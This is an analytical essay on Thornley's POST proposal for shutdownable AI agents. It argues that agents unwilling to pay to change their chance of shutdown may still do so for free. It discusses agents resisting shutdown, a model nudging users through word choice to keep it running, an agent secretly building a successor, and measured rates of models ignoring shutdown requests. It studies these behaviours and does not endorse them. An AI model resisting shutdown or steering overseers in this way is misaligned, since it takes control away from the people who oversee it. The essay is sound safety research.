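# Why an agent that will not pay to change its chance of shutdown may still change it for free

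## Agents that are neutral about when they are shut down

In AI safety, an agent is neutral about shutdown if it never gives anything up to change the odds of being shut down at one time rather than another. An agent here is an AI system that acts in pursuit of a goal, and the idea responds to the worry that a capable agent might stop people from switching it off. The fullest statement of the idea is the philosopher Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), which proposes training agents to have no preference between lives of different lengths and derives neutrality from that.

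A traveller who does not care whether she leaves at noon or at one will not pay to rebook, but she may well rebook if it is free. Similarly, an agent could be unwilling to give up anything to change its chance of shutdown, yet quite ready to change it when it has to give up nothing. The people who wanted to switch it off would then be no better off than if it had given something up to make the change. What a neutral agent does with a free opportunity depends on details of its decision rule that "never pay" does not specify.

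### The shutdown problem

Neutrality is an answer to the shutdown problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines this as the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Many systems do not pose this problem. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has no information about an off-switch and no way to interfere with one, so its goals make no difference to whether it shuts down. But an agent with web access, the ability to run code and some understanding of its own situation could copy itself to a new server or persuade its overseers not to shut it down, and for a great many goals it will achieve more by staying on.

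Thornley's First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed, where these actions affect only the probability of a press. Suppose the agent prefers what it expects to get if the button stays unpressed. Trying to prevent the press makes that outcome more likely, so an agent with a minimally sensible attitude to probabilities will reliably try to prevent it. An agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause the press.

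The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this describes the case that matters. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that a request can change preferences. His dog would rather eat what it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an artificial agent that receives a shutdown request learns that humans think its continued operation is dangerous. If it cares about what humans want, it will also see a difference between honouring the request and defying it, a difference the theorem assumes is absent.

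This is a fair point about agents that do care what humans want. Thornley's proposal is for agents that turn out not to. He presents it as a third line of defence, behind training agents to do what people want and training them to be averse to resisting shutdown. Current models mostly comply with shutdown requests, but not always. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, sent shutdown requests to seven models in the middle of software tasks and gave them a tool for checking that each request was genuine. Non-compliance rates were 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% in three settings, and the highest rate for one model in one setting was 11.7%.

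### Two ways of having no preference

A trajectory is one possible life of an agent, from start to shutdown, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. Thornley writes the trajectory of an agent that makes paperclips as a list of the number of paperclips it makes at each timestep. In ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩, for example, the agent makes five paperclips, then four, and shuts down at the third timestep, so the trajectory has length 2.

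In this work, "preference" refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random, sometimes taking X and sometimes Y. The definition does not cover what goes on inside the agent, and for the purpose of shutdown it doesn't need to, since people want to control what the agent does.

The proposal depends on the difference between two ways to lack a preference. Thornley's essay *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* illustrates both. Most people are indifferent between two envelopes that each contain three dollar bills. They have no preference, but any improvement to one envelope, even an extra dollar, would give them one. Someone torn between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown, each at a particular salary, would still have no preference if either salary rose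 by a dollar. This person has a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives some improvement or worsening of an option.

An agent's preferences are complete if it has no preferential gaps, meaning that it either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Decision theorists usually assume completeness, but it causes serious problems for shutdown.

### Why complete preferences give the agent a stake

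Suppose an agent's job is to earn money for its user. Let S be a short life, and let L1 and L2 be two longer lives of equal length in which the agent earns $1 and $2 respectively. To be useful, the agent must prefer L2 to L1, since otherwise it would choose at random between earning $1 and $2.

Suppose first that the agent lacks a preference between S and L1. Since its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between them, so it prefers any improvement on L1 to S. L2 is an improvement on L1, so the agent prefers L2 to S. Suppose instead that it lacks a preference between S and L2. Then it is indifferent between those, and since L1 is worse than L2, it prefers S to L1. The agent must therefore have a preference between the short life and at least one of the long ones.

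Adding more long lives, worth $3, $4 and so on, gives the agent more preferences between short and long lives, because the short life can tie with at most one of the long ones. Thornley counts the ties in a similar case, where an agent can discover from zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short life with a long one, and must have a preference in at least 30. Thornley admits that the example is tidier than any real agent would be, but a useful agent has to distinguish better results from worse ones at least roughly in this way, so ties will be rare. In the 2025 paper, he compares the target to a knife edge.

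An agent that prefers a long life to a short one has a reason to make early shutdown less likely. An agent that prefers a short life has a reason to bring shutdown about, which leaves humans in control but makes the agent a poor worker, particularly since it can get itself shut down by misbehaving. Having to make a small sacrifice will not always deter an agent from influencing shutdown. Thornley's Third Theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences and even a little patience, meaning that in some case it would accept less now for more later, will in some cases accept less now in order to manipulate the shutdown button later. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

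### Preferences only within a length

The way out that Thornley recommends is to drop completeness, and to drop it in one particular place. He proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two clauses:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

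To be useful, an agent that satisfies POST has preferences between trajectories of the same length. It has none between trajectories of different lengths, so that it won't care when it is shut down. If it could pick its own trajectory, it would choose a length at random and then reliably choose one of the best trajectories of that length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen et al., 2026) describes this behaviour and tests a way of training it.

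The agent has no preference between a short life X and a long life Y, and none between X and an improved long life Y+, yet it prefers Y+ to Y. This pattern can look incoherent because it can't be represented by giving each option a single utility number. If X has the same number as Y and the same number as Y+, then Y and Y+ must have the same number too. Thornley replies that the problem is the use of a single number, since people choose like this all the time and there is nothing odd about it. In his example, he picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream on Monday. On Tuesday the shop has chocolate chips for the mint, and he still picks at random. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and he reliably takes the mint with chips over the plain mint.

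The agent's gaps go much further than his. He concedes that he would always choose the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it, but under POST no change is large enough to produce a preference between trajectories of different lengths. An agent that wants paperclips and satisfies POST would choose at random between ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 1000000, shutdown⟩. This is strange behavior for an agent that wants paperclips, but POST requires it, and the condition is meant to hold whatever the agent has come to value.

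### Lotteries, and the exact rule

Outside toy environments, an agent picks an action without knowing which trajectory will follow. Each action gives it a lottery, which is a probability distribution over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs and may differ from the true chances. For example, a lottery might give a probability of 0.6 to trajectories of length 1 and 0.4 to trajectories of length 2.

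Two lotteries are same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, even if the probabilities differ. A lottery with probability 0.9 on length 1 and 0.1 on length 2 is same-length with the one just described, although it makes an early shutdown much more likely. A lottery in which length 1 is certain is not same-length with either of these, because it gives length 2 no probability.

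It also helps to have a term for how good a lottery is if the agent's life turns out to have a given length. Call this the lottery's utility at that length: its expected utility on the supposition that the agent lives for exactly so many timesteps. Thornley's rule, Neutrality, can now be put exactly. For any two lotteries X and Y, suppose that

1. X and Y are same-length lotteries;
2. at some length with positive probability, the agent prefers X to Y, on the supposition that its life has that length;
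3. at every length with positive probability, the agent either prefers X to Y or is indifferent between them, on the same supposition.

The agent reliably chooses X over Y if X has at least as much utility as Y at every trajectory length and more at one or more lengths. Thornley proves that Neutrality follows from two premises. The first is POST, extended from trajectories to lotteries, and the second is a condition that the agent won't pay to shift probability between options when it has no preference between them.

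Cullen and colleagues give language models choices like the following. A model is drafting a mayor's speech, which will be scored from 0 to 10. There is a 60% probability of shutdown after 60,000 timesteps, in which case the draft scores 4, and a 40% probability of shutdown after 110,000 timesteps, in which case it scores 9. The model can spend time on a process that changes these probabilities to 30% and 70%, but the time spent makes the speech worse, so it will score 3 at the earlier shutdown or 8 at the later one.

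A model that maximised its expected score would change the odds, because changing them gives 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5 and leaving them alone gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0. A neutral model that cares about the score would leave them alone. Both options allow the same two lengths, and leaving the odds alone scores better at each, 4 against 3 and 9 against 8, so all three conditions hold. The figures of 60% and 40% don't affect this result, because the probabilities of the lengths matter only in the first condition of neutrality, which requires only that they be above zero.

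### Why a capable agent never faces a plain choice of lengths

One worry about POST is that the agent will treat "resist shutdown" and "allow shutdown" as a long life and a short one, have no preference between them, and choose at random, resisting half the time. Thornley's answer is that a competent agent never sees the choice that way, because it is never certain that an action will work. Resisting might leave a probability of 0.01 that shutdown comes at the first timestep and 0.99 that it comes at the second, while allowing it might reverse those probabilities. The probabilities differ greatly, but the two options are still same-length lotteries, so Neutrality can apply to them.

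The general argument that the lotteries on offer are same-length depends on how agents update their beliefs. Suppose the lotteries were not same-length. Then the agent would give some length positive probability if it took one action and zero probability if it took another. If it took the second action and updated in the standard way, by conditioning on its evidence, it could never raise that probability above zero, whatever it observed. Even if a perfectly reliable source told it that its life would have that length, it would not believe the source. It might then accept a bet that would lose it everything it owned if the source was right and win it nothing if the source was wrong. A competent agent would not do this, so it must keep some probability, however small, on every length that has positive probability under any of its available actions.

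The reasoning is sound for an ideal agent, even one whose doubt is as small as one chance in a billion. It is less clear whether trained systems reason this carefully. If a system treated a remote possibility as impossible, Neutrality would not apply to its choice, and it would again choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it.

### Four kinds of shift

If the lotteries are always same-length, the first condition of Neutrality is always met, and everything depends on how utility at each length changes when the agent changes the probabilities. In each choice, the default is the option that counts as leaving the chance of shutdown alone. A shift is a change from the default in the probabilities of the different lengths, and there are four kinds.

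- A *costly shift* lowers utility at some length and raises it at none.
- A *free shift* leaves utility at every length as it was.
- A *profitable shift* raises utility at some length and lowers it at none.
- A *mixed shift* raises utility at one length and lowers it at another.

The speechwriting case can illustrate all four. Every shift in the table lowers the probability of the earlier shutdown from 60% to 30%. The default and the costly shift follow Cullen and colleagues' description, but the scores for the other three shifts are invented for comparison.

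| Option | Score if shutdown comes at 60,000 timesteps | Score if shutdown comes at 110,000 timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 9 |
| Costly shift | 3 | 8 |
| Free shift | 4 | 9 |
| Profitable shift | 5 | 9 |
| Mixed shift | 3 | 10 |

A shift can be costly without lowering the score at every length. Scores of 4 and 8 would be enough, since the model would lose a point at the later shutdown and gain nothing at the earlier one. Neutrality rules out costly shifts, but it neither requires nor forbids free ones.

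## A costly way to avoid shutdown, and why the agent refuses it

In Thornley's main example of a costly shift, developers try to train an agent to share human goals, but it ends up caring only about making paperclips. The agent recognises that people want to shut it down, and it can either let them or resist.

| Option | If shutdown comes at timestep 2 | If shutdown comes at timestep 3 |
|---|---|---|
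| Allow | ⟨1, shutdown⟩, probability 0.9 | ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩, probability 0.1 |
| Resist | ⟨0, shutdown⟩, probability 0.1 | ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩, probability 0.9 |

Resisting shutdown uses effort that would have produced one paperclip at the first timestep. But the agent will then very probably still be running at the second timestep, when it expects to make two.

An agent that maximised its expected number of paperclips would resist, since Allow gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 and Resist gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If it could make enough paperclips at the first timestep, it would give up any amount below 1.6 for the same change in the odds of shutdown.

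A neutral agent compares the options one length at a time. If shutdown comes at timestep 2, Allow gives 1 paperclip and Resist gives 0. If it comes at timestep 3, Allow gives 3 and Resist gives 2. Both lengths are possible under either option, and Allow gives more paperclips at each, so the agent reliably allows shutdown.

The neutral agent would still choose Allow if the stakes were higher. Suppose it could make 1,000 paperclips at the second timestep instead of 2. The expected totals would then be 101 for Allow and 900 for Resist, but Allow would still be one paperclip better at each length. The agent would also choose Allow if resisting reduced its output by only a thousandth of a paperclip, since any reduction is enough.

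### The costly-shifts principle

Thornley derives this behaviour from a principle he calls "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts". Roughly, if an agent has no preference between several outcomes, it prefers not to pay to make some of them more likely and others less. The principle is not specific to shutdown.

Thornley illustrates this with an ice cream shop that gives away free ice creams and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. A customer has no preference between any of the five flavours on the wheel. The server offers to bias the wheel towards any flavour the customer chooses for a dollar, although he can't rule any flavour out. Thornley expects the customer to refuse. He thinks the customer would also refuse if the dollar were due only when the wheel landed on one particular flavour, or if the server made one flavour blander instead of charging a dollar. These variations matter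 because shifting the chance of shutdown may lower utility at just one length.

The exact principle compares two lotteries. X leads to X₁ with probability p₁, to X₂ with probability p₂, and so on up to Xₙ. Y leads to Y₁ with probability q₁, to Y₂ with probability q₂, and so on up to Yₙ. These results may themselves be lotteries. The agent prefers X to Y if

1. it has no preference between any two of X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ;
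2. for at least one i, it prefers Xᵢ to Yᵢ;
3. for every i, it either prefers Xᵢ to Yᵢ or is indifferent between them;
4. all the probabilities are above zero and below one.

In the shop, X is the fair wheel and Y is the biased one. Each Yᵢ gives the customer the same flavour as Xᵢ but leaves them a dollar poorer.

Thornley gives two further reasons to expect competent agents to follow the principle. The first uses a case where customers can choose a flavour or spin the wheel on Mondays, while on Tuesdays they have to spin but can bribe the server. Someone who broke the principle would be willing to spin on Monday and pay a bribe on Tuesday. Paying is odd unless she likes some flavours more than others, and if she does, it is odd that she leaves Monday's result to the wheel.

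This argument is most convincing for a customer who likes all the flavours equally. It is less clear what to say about preferential gaps. A familiar way to model them is to represent the agent by a set of scoring systems and say that it prefers one option to another only if every system agrees.

Suppose each of the paperclip agent's systems adds a different bonus b, positive or negative, to every life of length 2. The bonus never changes the ranking of two lives of the same length, but any short life beats any long one on some systems and loses to it on others, as POST requires. With the bonus, Allow scores 1.2 + 0.1b and Resist scores 1.8 + 0.9b. If b is 0, Resist scores higher, 1.8 to 1.2. If b is −1, Allow scores higher, 1.1 to 0.9. Because the systems disagree, this agent has no preference between Allow and Resist, and will sometimes resist.

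An agent can therefore satisfy POST and still pay to avoid shutdown, and only the costly-shifts principle rules this out. It is debatable whether a rational agent with gaps in its preferences has to accept that principle. For someone building an agent, it matters more whether training will produce one that follows the principle.

Thornley's second reason is about training. Many agents that learn from rewards start out choosing at random. If an agent that fetches coffee picks at random between two identical cups, its trainers have no reason to correct it. But if a barista hands over either cup with equal probability, and the agent bribes the barista to favour the cup on the right, it spends the user's money on something the user doesn't want, so training will discourage the bribe. Thornley thinks this generalises, because when a trained agent chooses at random between two options, the user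 probably doesn't mind which it takes, and so would rather it didn't pay to influence the result.

But the length of the agent's life is an exception to that generalisation. Developers who train for POST deliberately make the agent choose at random between lengths, whether or not the user prefers one. A user whose agent earns money every day would often like it to keep running, and might be glad if it spent a little to do so. Training for usefulness alone could then reward the agent for paying. Either the agent has to carry over what it learned from cases like the coffee cups, or its developers have to train it specifically not to pay to change the length of its life.

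### From the principle to Neutrality

Given the principle, the proof of Neutrality is short. Take two lotteries X and Y that meet the three conditions of Neutrality.

1. Divide each lottery by length. X₁ is what X gives the agent if its life has the shortest possible length, X₂ is what X gives at the next shortest, and so on. Do the same for Y. Allow, for example, divides into ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.9 and ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.1.
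2. Since X and Y are same-length, each part of X has a partner in Y, and every part has a probability above zero. If there are at least two possible lengths, every probability is also below one. (If there is only one, the agent has no odds to shift and simply prefers the better lottery.)
3. The parts of X differ from one another in length, so the agent has no preference between any two of them.
4. At some length the agent prefers X's part to Y's, and at every other length it either prefers X's part or is indifferent. In the example, it prefers Allow's part at both lengths.
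5. These are all the conditions of the costly-shifts principle. The agent therefore prefers X to Y, which means that it reliably chooses X.

The third step uses the extended form of POST, under which the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. Thornley derives this form from POST and three conditions that he expects competent agents to meet. One of these conditions is that their preferences never run in a circle.

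The fourth step requires a strict loss. If resisting used up no paperclips, Resist would give 1 at the shorter length and 3 at the longer one, as Allow does. The agent would then be indifferent between the two options at each length, so the second condition of the principle would fail and the proof would not show which option the agent chooses.

A different argument for Neutrality has the same limit. In unpublished work that Thornley describes, Sami Petersen starts from POST and sorts trajectories into comparability classes. Two trajectories belong to the same class if there is no preferential gap between them, so under POST, trajectories of different lengths fall into different classes. By Petersen's principle, the agent prefers X to Y if X is at least as good as Y within every class and better within at least one.

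### From Neutrality to never resisting

Neutrality applies to options two at a time, but an agent usually has more than two, so Thornley adds a condition called Maximality. Under Maximality, the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available option, and it chooses at random among the options that remain.

Suppose the paperclip agent has a third option, Retool, in which it spends the first timestep improving its machinery. Retooling leaves the odds of shutdown the same as under Allow. The agent makes no paperclips at the first timestep but makes five at the second if it is still running.

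| Option | Total if shutdown comes at timestep 2 | Total if shutdown comes at timestep 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 |
| Retool | 0 | 5 |

Neutrality doesn't determine the choice between Allow and Retool, because each is better at one length. But the agent prefers each of them to Resist, which is no better than Retool at the shorter length and worse at the longer one. Either preference would be enough to eliminate Resist. If nothing else in the agent's preferences separates Allow from Retool, it picks one of them at random.

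To extend this result to other situations, Thornley needs a condition he calls Resisting Shutdown is Costly to hold in them too. It holds in a situation if, for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is an available same-length way of allowing it that is better at some length and at least as good at every other length.

By Neutrality, for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that the agent prefers. By Maximality, the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. So the agent never resists when the condition holds. A parallel argument shows that it never tries to cause its own shutdown when doing that is costly.

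This argument is valid, but the condition assumes exactly what Neutrality needs to apply, so the conclusion depends mostly on how often the condition is true. Thornley thinks it almost always is, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent can almost never also spend directly on what it values. If it spent those resources that way instead, it could do better at some length and no worse at any other.

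Suppose an agent could spend a minute either copying itself to another server to resist shutdown or making an extra paperclip. If it made the paperclip, it would have it whether shutdown came early or late. Resisting should be compared with the best use of that minute, so it isn't enough to show that resisting leaves the agent no worse off than doing nothing.

The condition holds only if resisting shutdown uses up something the agent has another use for. An agent waiting overnight for a reply, for example, may have idle processors and no other work to give them. Thornley claims only that such situations are rare, and this is easier to support because any loss, however small, satisfies the condition.

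Neutrality requires the agent to choose the better option reliably, even if the options differ by only a second of computing time. But a difference that small may affect the agent's rewards too little for training to produce a reliable preference.

Developers can address this by making resistance more costly. Thornley suggests making it use more resources, or pledging not to trade with agents that resist. Developers can also train agents to dislike resisting. If that training only partly works, a maximiser that stands to gain enough will still resist. But for a neutral agent, even a slight dislike of resisting counts as a cost, so it will avoid resisting unless doing so brings a compensating gain at one of the lengths.

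### The parked car and the tax dodger

The neutral agent appears to choose between Allow and Resist by dominance reasoning, which recommends an option because it is better however some uncertain matter turns out. Decision theorists have reason to be suspicious of this, because dominance reasoning can go badly wrong when the choice itself affects how the matter turns out. Richard Jeffrey, Robert Nozick and James Joyce all described such cases, and Thornley responds to Joyce's.

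In Joyce's case, a shady character offers to protect a driver's parked car for $10. Whether she comes back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, she will wish she had kept the money. But that doesn't mean she should refuse, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Suppose a new windscreen costs $400, and paying lowers the probability of damage from 0.9 to 0.1. Her expected loss is then $50 if she pays and $360 if she doesn't.

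Thorstad makes the same kind of objection by comparing the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either the government will jail you for not paying or it won't, and in both cases you'd be better off not having paid. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. In Thorstad's view, an agent that is fully neutral and useful, by the measures that Cullen and colleagues use, thinks in a similar way. It does as well as it can given each possible length of its life, but does not consider that it could make its life longer. He then uses a simple grid-based game to argue that such agents perform worse.

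Thornley's reply to the parked car example is that the driver has a preference the agent lacks. The driver would rather pay $10 and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a smashed one. Paying makes sense because it mostly replaces the second outcome with the first. Resist likewise mostly replaces ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩. But the agent has no preference between these trajectories, because they have different lengths, so it gains nothing it cares about by paying for the exchange.

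The same reply applies to the tax dodger's argument. Most people would rather pay their taxes and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. Without that preference, the argument would be much harder to fault.

If a driver is about to sell her car to a scrapyard that pays the same price whatever state the windscreen is in, she can know that $10 would protect the windscreen and still be right not to spend it. A neutral agent can likewise have accurate beliefs about how its actions affect the odds of shutdown. So Thorstad's description is not quite right, since the agent may well consider that it could extend its life and simply have no preference for doing so. The comparison is imperfect because the driver is indifferent about the windscreen, whereas the agent has a preferential gap. That gap alone doesn't imply that the agent will refuse a costly way to avoid shutdown, so the reply still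 needs the costly-shifts principle.

With that principle, Thornley has a good answer to the charge that the agent reasons badly, but he has not shown that people should want an agent with these preferences. In the paperclip case they should be pleased, since they want to shut the agent down and have no use for its paperclips. But suppose the numbers stand for dollars that an agent earns for its user, and the threat is an accidental shutdown that nobody wants. By refusing to spend a dollar on preventing it, the agent lowers the user's expected earnings from $1.80 to $1.20. This is a drawback of the proposal even if the agent makes no mistake by its own standards, and it is closer to Thorstad's worry.

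The reply also assumes that the training worked. An agent that was trained to satisfy POST but ended up preferring ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ to ⟨1, shutdown⟩ would be in the same position as Joyce's driver. If it valued trajectories by their total number of paperclips, it would be right to resist, and better reasoning would only make it more likely to do so.

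## A free way to avoid shutdown, and what the agent may do

Suppose the paperclip agent could resist shutdown and still make its paperclip at the first timestep, perhaps because it could resist while doing its ordinary work. The rest of Thornley's example stays the same.

| Option | If shutdown comes at timestep 2 | If shutdown comes at timestep 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | ⟨1, shutdown⟩, probability 0.9 | ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩, probability 0.1 |
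| Free Resist | ⟨1, shutdown⟩, probability 0.1 | ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩, probability 0.9 |

Both options now give 1 paperclip at the shorter length and 3 at the longer one. Resisting shutdown changes only the odds of each length, so it is a free shift.

Neutrality applies only when one option is better than the other at some length. Neither Allow nor Free Resist is better at any length, so Neutrality neither forbids nor requires resisting.

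Losing a thousandth of a paperclip by resisting is enough to make the agent reliably allow shutdown, and gaining a thousandth at one length of life, with no loss at the other, would make it reliably resist. Preferential gaps were supposed to stop such small differences from creating a preference. They do so between lives of different lengths, because no improvement to a long life makes the agent prefer it to a short one. But Allow and Free Resist offer the same two lives at different odds, and here even the smallest improvement to either option creates a preference.

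### The persuasive sentence

In 2024, a reader described a realistic case of this kind in the comments on Thornley's essay about incomplete preferences. A model is superhuman at persuasion and at predicting how its users will react. It can complete a sentence in two ways that make equal progress towards its goal, but one also makes the user more reluctant to press the shutdown button. The model has to finish the sentence somehow, so choosing that ending takes no extra effort. The reader asked whether a model with many such opportunities would end up manipulating its users into leaving it on, without ever giving anything up to do so.

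The case is closer to present-day AI than the paperclip factory is. A language model affects people mainly through what it writes, and much of what it writes affects how willing they are to keep using it.

Thornley agreed that an agent won't prefer to refrain from preventing shutdown if doing so requires giving up nothing. He had suggested in his essay that people could probably arrange things so that the agent always has to give up at least a little to prevent shutdown, but he conceded that the reader's example suggests this may not always be possible. He added that an agent that satisfies POST won't prefer to prevent shutdown for free, either. It will lack a preference and choose at random, so if it has many free opportunities to affect the timing of shutdown, it won't reliably choose to delay shutdown rather than hasten it.

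If he is right, the model will not systematically steer its users towards keeping it on, but it will still interfere with their decision. An agent that tossed a fair coin between Allow and Free Resist would lower the probability of shutdown at timestep 2 from 0.9 to 0.5.

The reply also infers a lack of preference from POST too quickly. POST is about lives of different lengths, but the two endings give the model two lotteries over the same lengths. An agent can choose at random between a guaranteed short life and a guaranteed long one, and still reliably choose better odds of the long one. Whether it does depends on how it makes the choices that Neutrality leaves open.

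### What decides when Neutrality doesn't

Neutrality has to leave some choices open, or the agent would be of little use. In an example from Thornley's essay, an agent can spend or invest. Spending gives it a utility of 1 at the first timestep and nothing afterwards, while investing gives it nothing at the first timestep and 10 at every later one. Spending is better if shutdown comes right after the first timestep, and investing is better if it comes any later. An earlier version of Neutrality, called Timestep Dominance, doesn't determine which the agent should choose, but people who want a useful agent will usually want it to invest.

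The agent therefore needs a further rule to complete its preferences. Thornley wrote that he and Sami Petersen were still working out what that rule should be, and gave one candidate. Under this candidate, the agent first discards every option that Timestep Dominance rules out, then picks the remaining option with the highest expected total utility. An agent following this rule will invest if early shutdown is unlikely.

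The same candidate makes the agent take the free shift every time. Neither Allow nor Free Resist is ruled out, so the agent compares their expected totals. The total for Allow is 1.2, as before, and the total for Free Resist is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8.

If resisting meant a thousandth of a paperclip fewer at each length, its expected total would still be 2.799, but the agent would discard it at the first step. The agent behaves like an ordinary maximiser, except that it won't give up even a thousandth of a paperclip for a change in the odds that adds 1.6 paperclips to its expected total. It will take that change whenever it is free. In the reader's case, it would always choose the ending that made the user more reluctant, which Thornley's consolation was meant to rule out.

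The candidate also needs a restriction to be consistent with POST. Another reader asked whether the agent would prefer making $1 in one timestep or $1 million in two. Thornley answered that Timestep Dominance leaves this open, so another principle, such as his candidate, could decide it. But if both results are certain, POST requires the agent to choose between them at random. The candidate can therefore apply only to same-length options. Even with this restriction, it makes the agent always take the free shift.

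In the 2025 paper, Thornley appeals to a condition that points the other way. It generalises a principle he calls Better Chances, on which an agent that prefers one result to another prefers a higher chance of it. In the general form, if the agent has no preference between two results, it has no preference about their chances either. Together with the extended form of POST, this implies that moving probability between lengths makes a lottery neither better nor worse. An agent that meets the condition has no preference between Allow and Free Resist, and under Maximality it chooses one of them at random. (Neutrality+, which adds up the utilities at each length and ignores the odds, gives both options a total of 4 and leaves the same tie.)

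An agent that never pays to change its chance of shutdown may always take a free shift, or take it only sometimes. If it stuck with the default whenever it lacked a preference, as some decision theorists suppose agents do, it would never take the shift. Thornley rejects defining a lack of preference as sticking with the default, partly because some sets of options have no obvious default.

In a comment on Thornley's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a related argument that whether these agents resist shutdown may depend on preferences the proposal leaves unspecified, since resisting will often bring a benefit at some trajectory length. He saw no problem with agents that had no further preferences, except that they would be crippled because they wouldn't invest. This fairly describes the 2024 proposal's difficulty, because the candidate rule that makes the agent invest also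 gives it an interest in staying on.

Greenblatt's own example was a paperclip agent that builds a successor in secret, which makes an early shutdown less likely. Timestep Dominance may not rule this out, even though building the successor openly would take less effort. In cases where nobody shuts the agent down before it finishes, secrecy may produce more paperclips, because people who know about the successor will be better placed to fight it.

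Thornley called this a nice point. He replied that an agent that acts openly and isn't shut down has reason to expect better prospects, because people seem more willing to cooperate than it had thought, and this could make openness the better option after all. Greenblatt thought it very unclear why people would have left such an agent running. He offered the example as a worst case and did not claim that its details were realistic. Even so, it shows that an agent can put effort into avoiding shutdown without being worse off overall, if the same effort also serves its goal in another way.

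### Not minding

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) defends agents with preferential gaps against the charge that they will make choices that leave them worse off by their own standards. In the discussion that followed, Petersen explained why Thornley's agent has to regard several lives as permissible. If it has no preference between them, he wrote, it "doesn't mind" picking any one over any other, and so it doesn't mind changing the odds of getting each one.

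This is reassuring when the agent would have to give something up to change its chance of shutdown. But if the agent doesn't mind whether that chance changes, it also has no reason to refuse a free change, and people who want to be able to shut it down need it to refuse.

Petersen's essay borrows the philosopher Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices that are permissible given an agent's preferences, the choices that are mandatory, and the choices the agent actually makes. Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Walking to either is permissible and neither is mandatory, but the mule does walk to one of them.

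Petersen's argument doesn't depend on which option the mule takes. He wants to show that an agent can act on a plan without acquiring a preference for it, and one walk to the hay doesn't show that the mule prefers hay. But the choice matters a lot to the owner of the hay, and the developers of a neutral agent are in the owner's position. They would like free shifts to be forbidden, and Maximality implies only that free shifts are not mandatory.

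A lack of preference also doesn't determine how often the agent makes free changes to its chance of shutdown. On Thornley's definition, an agent that made such a change 99 times in 100 would still lack a preference, since it sometimes declined. Thornley notes that in current systems, a deterministic neural network outputs a probability for each action, and the system then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. Training shapes the probabilities, so a model rewarded for pleasing its users might very often choose sentences that keep them happy to have it running, but not reliably enough to count as preferring those sentences.

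Developers could try to train for an even split, but it isn't obvious that they should want one. Cullen and colleagues score an agent's neutrality with a formula that Thorstad sets out in his critique. If Pr(L = l) is the probability that the agent's life has length l, the score is

−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l),

where the sum runs over the possible lengths. With two possible lengths, the score reaches its maximum of 1 when they are equally likely. This is a sensible measure in the games that Cullen and colleagues use, where the agent picks its length directly and an even split shows that it has no favourite. It would be a bad target in the choice between Allow and Free Resist. An agent that always allowed shutdown would leave the odds at 0.9 and 0.1 and score about 0.47, while one that resisted half the time would make the lengths equally likely and score 1.

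Thorstad gives a small example of an even split. A game lasts two timesteps, but the agent can press a button to add three more, which lets it collect more coins. A standard agent often learns to press the button, while a fully neutral agent presses it half the time, however many extra coins there are. Thorstad objects that this is too seldom, since a longer game would let the agent do more good. But if pressing the button stood for talking a user out of a shutdown, half the time would be far too often.

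### Twenty free chances

The reader who described the persuasive sentence was worried about a model with many such opportunities, and small effects do add up. Suppose a model gets 20 free opportunities to make shutdown less likely, and each one it takes cuts the current probability of shutdown by a tenth. If it takes each opportunity half the time, independently of the others, then each one multiplies the probability by 0.95 on average, halfway between 0.9 and 1. After all 20, an average of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the original probability remains. People who began with a 90% chance of shutting the model down would end up with about 32% on average.

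| How often the model takes a free chance | Average share of the original probability left after 20 chances |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| One time in 10 | 82% |
| Half the time | 36% |
| 99 times in 100 | 12% |
| Always | 12% |

The last row describes the agent that follows Thornley's 2024 candidate. By his definition, the agent in the row above has no preference, but the people trying to shut it down would hardly notice the difference.

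In this example, every free chance is one to delay shutdown. Thornley's consolation is stronger if the chances point both ways. Suppose the probability of shutdown starts at 30%, and that 10 of the free chances would cut it by a tenth while the other 10 would raise it by a tenth. If the model again takes each one half the time, the average multiplier is 0.95¹⁰ × 1.05¹⁰, or about 0.98, so the average probability of shutdown hardly moves. In a single run, the probability could end up between about 10% and 78%, though results near those extremes would be very rare. The model would add noise to a decision that belongs to its users, but it would not push them in one direction.

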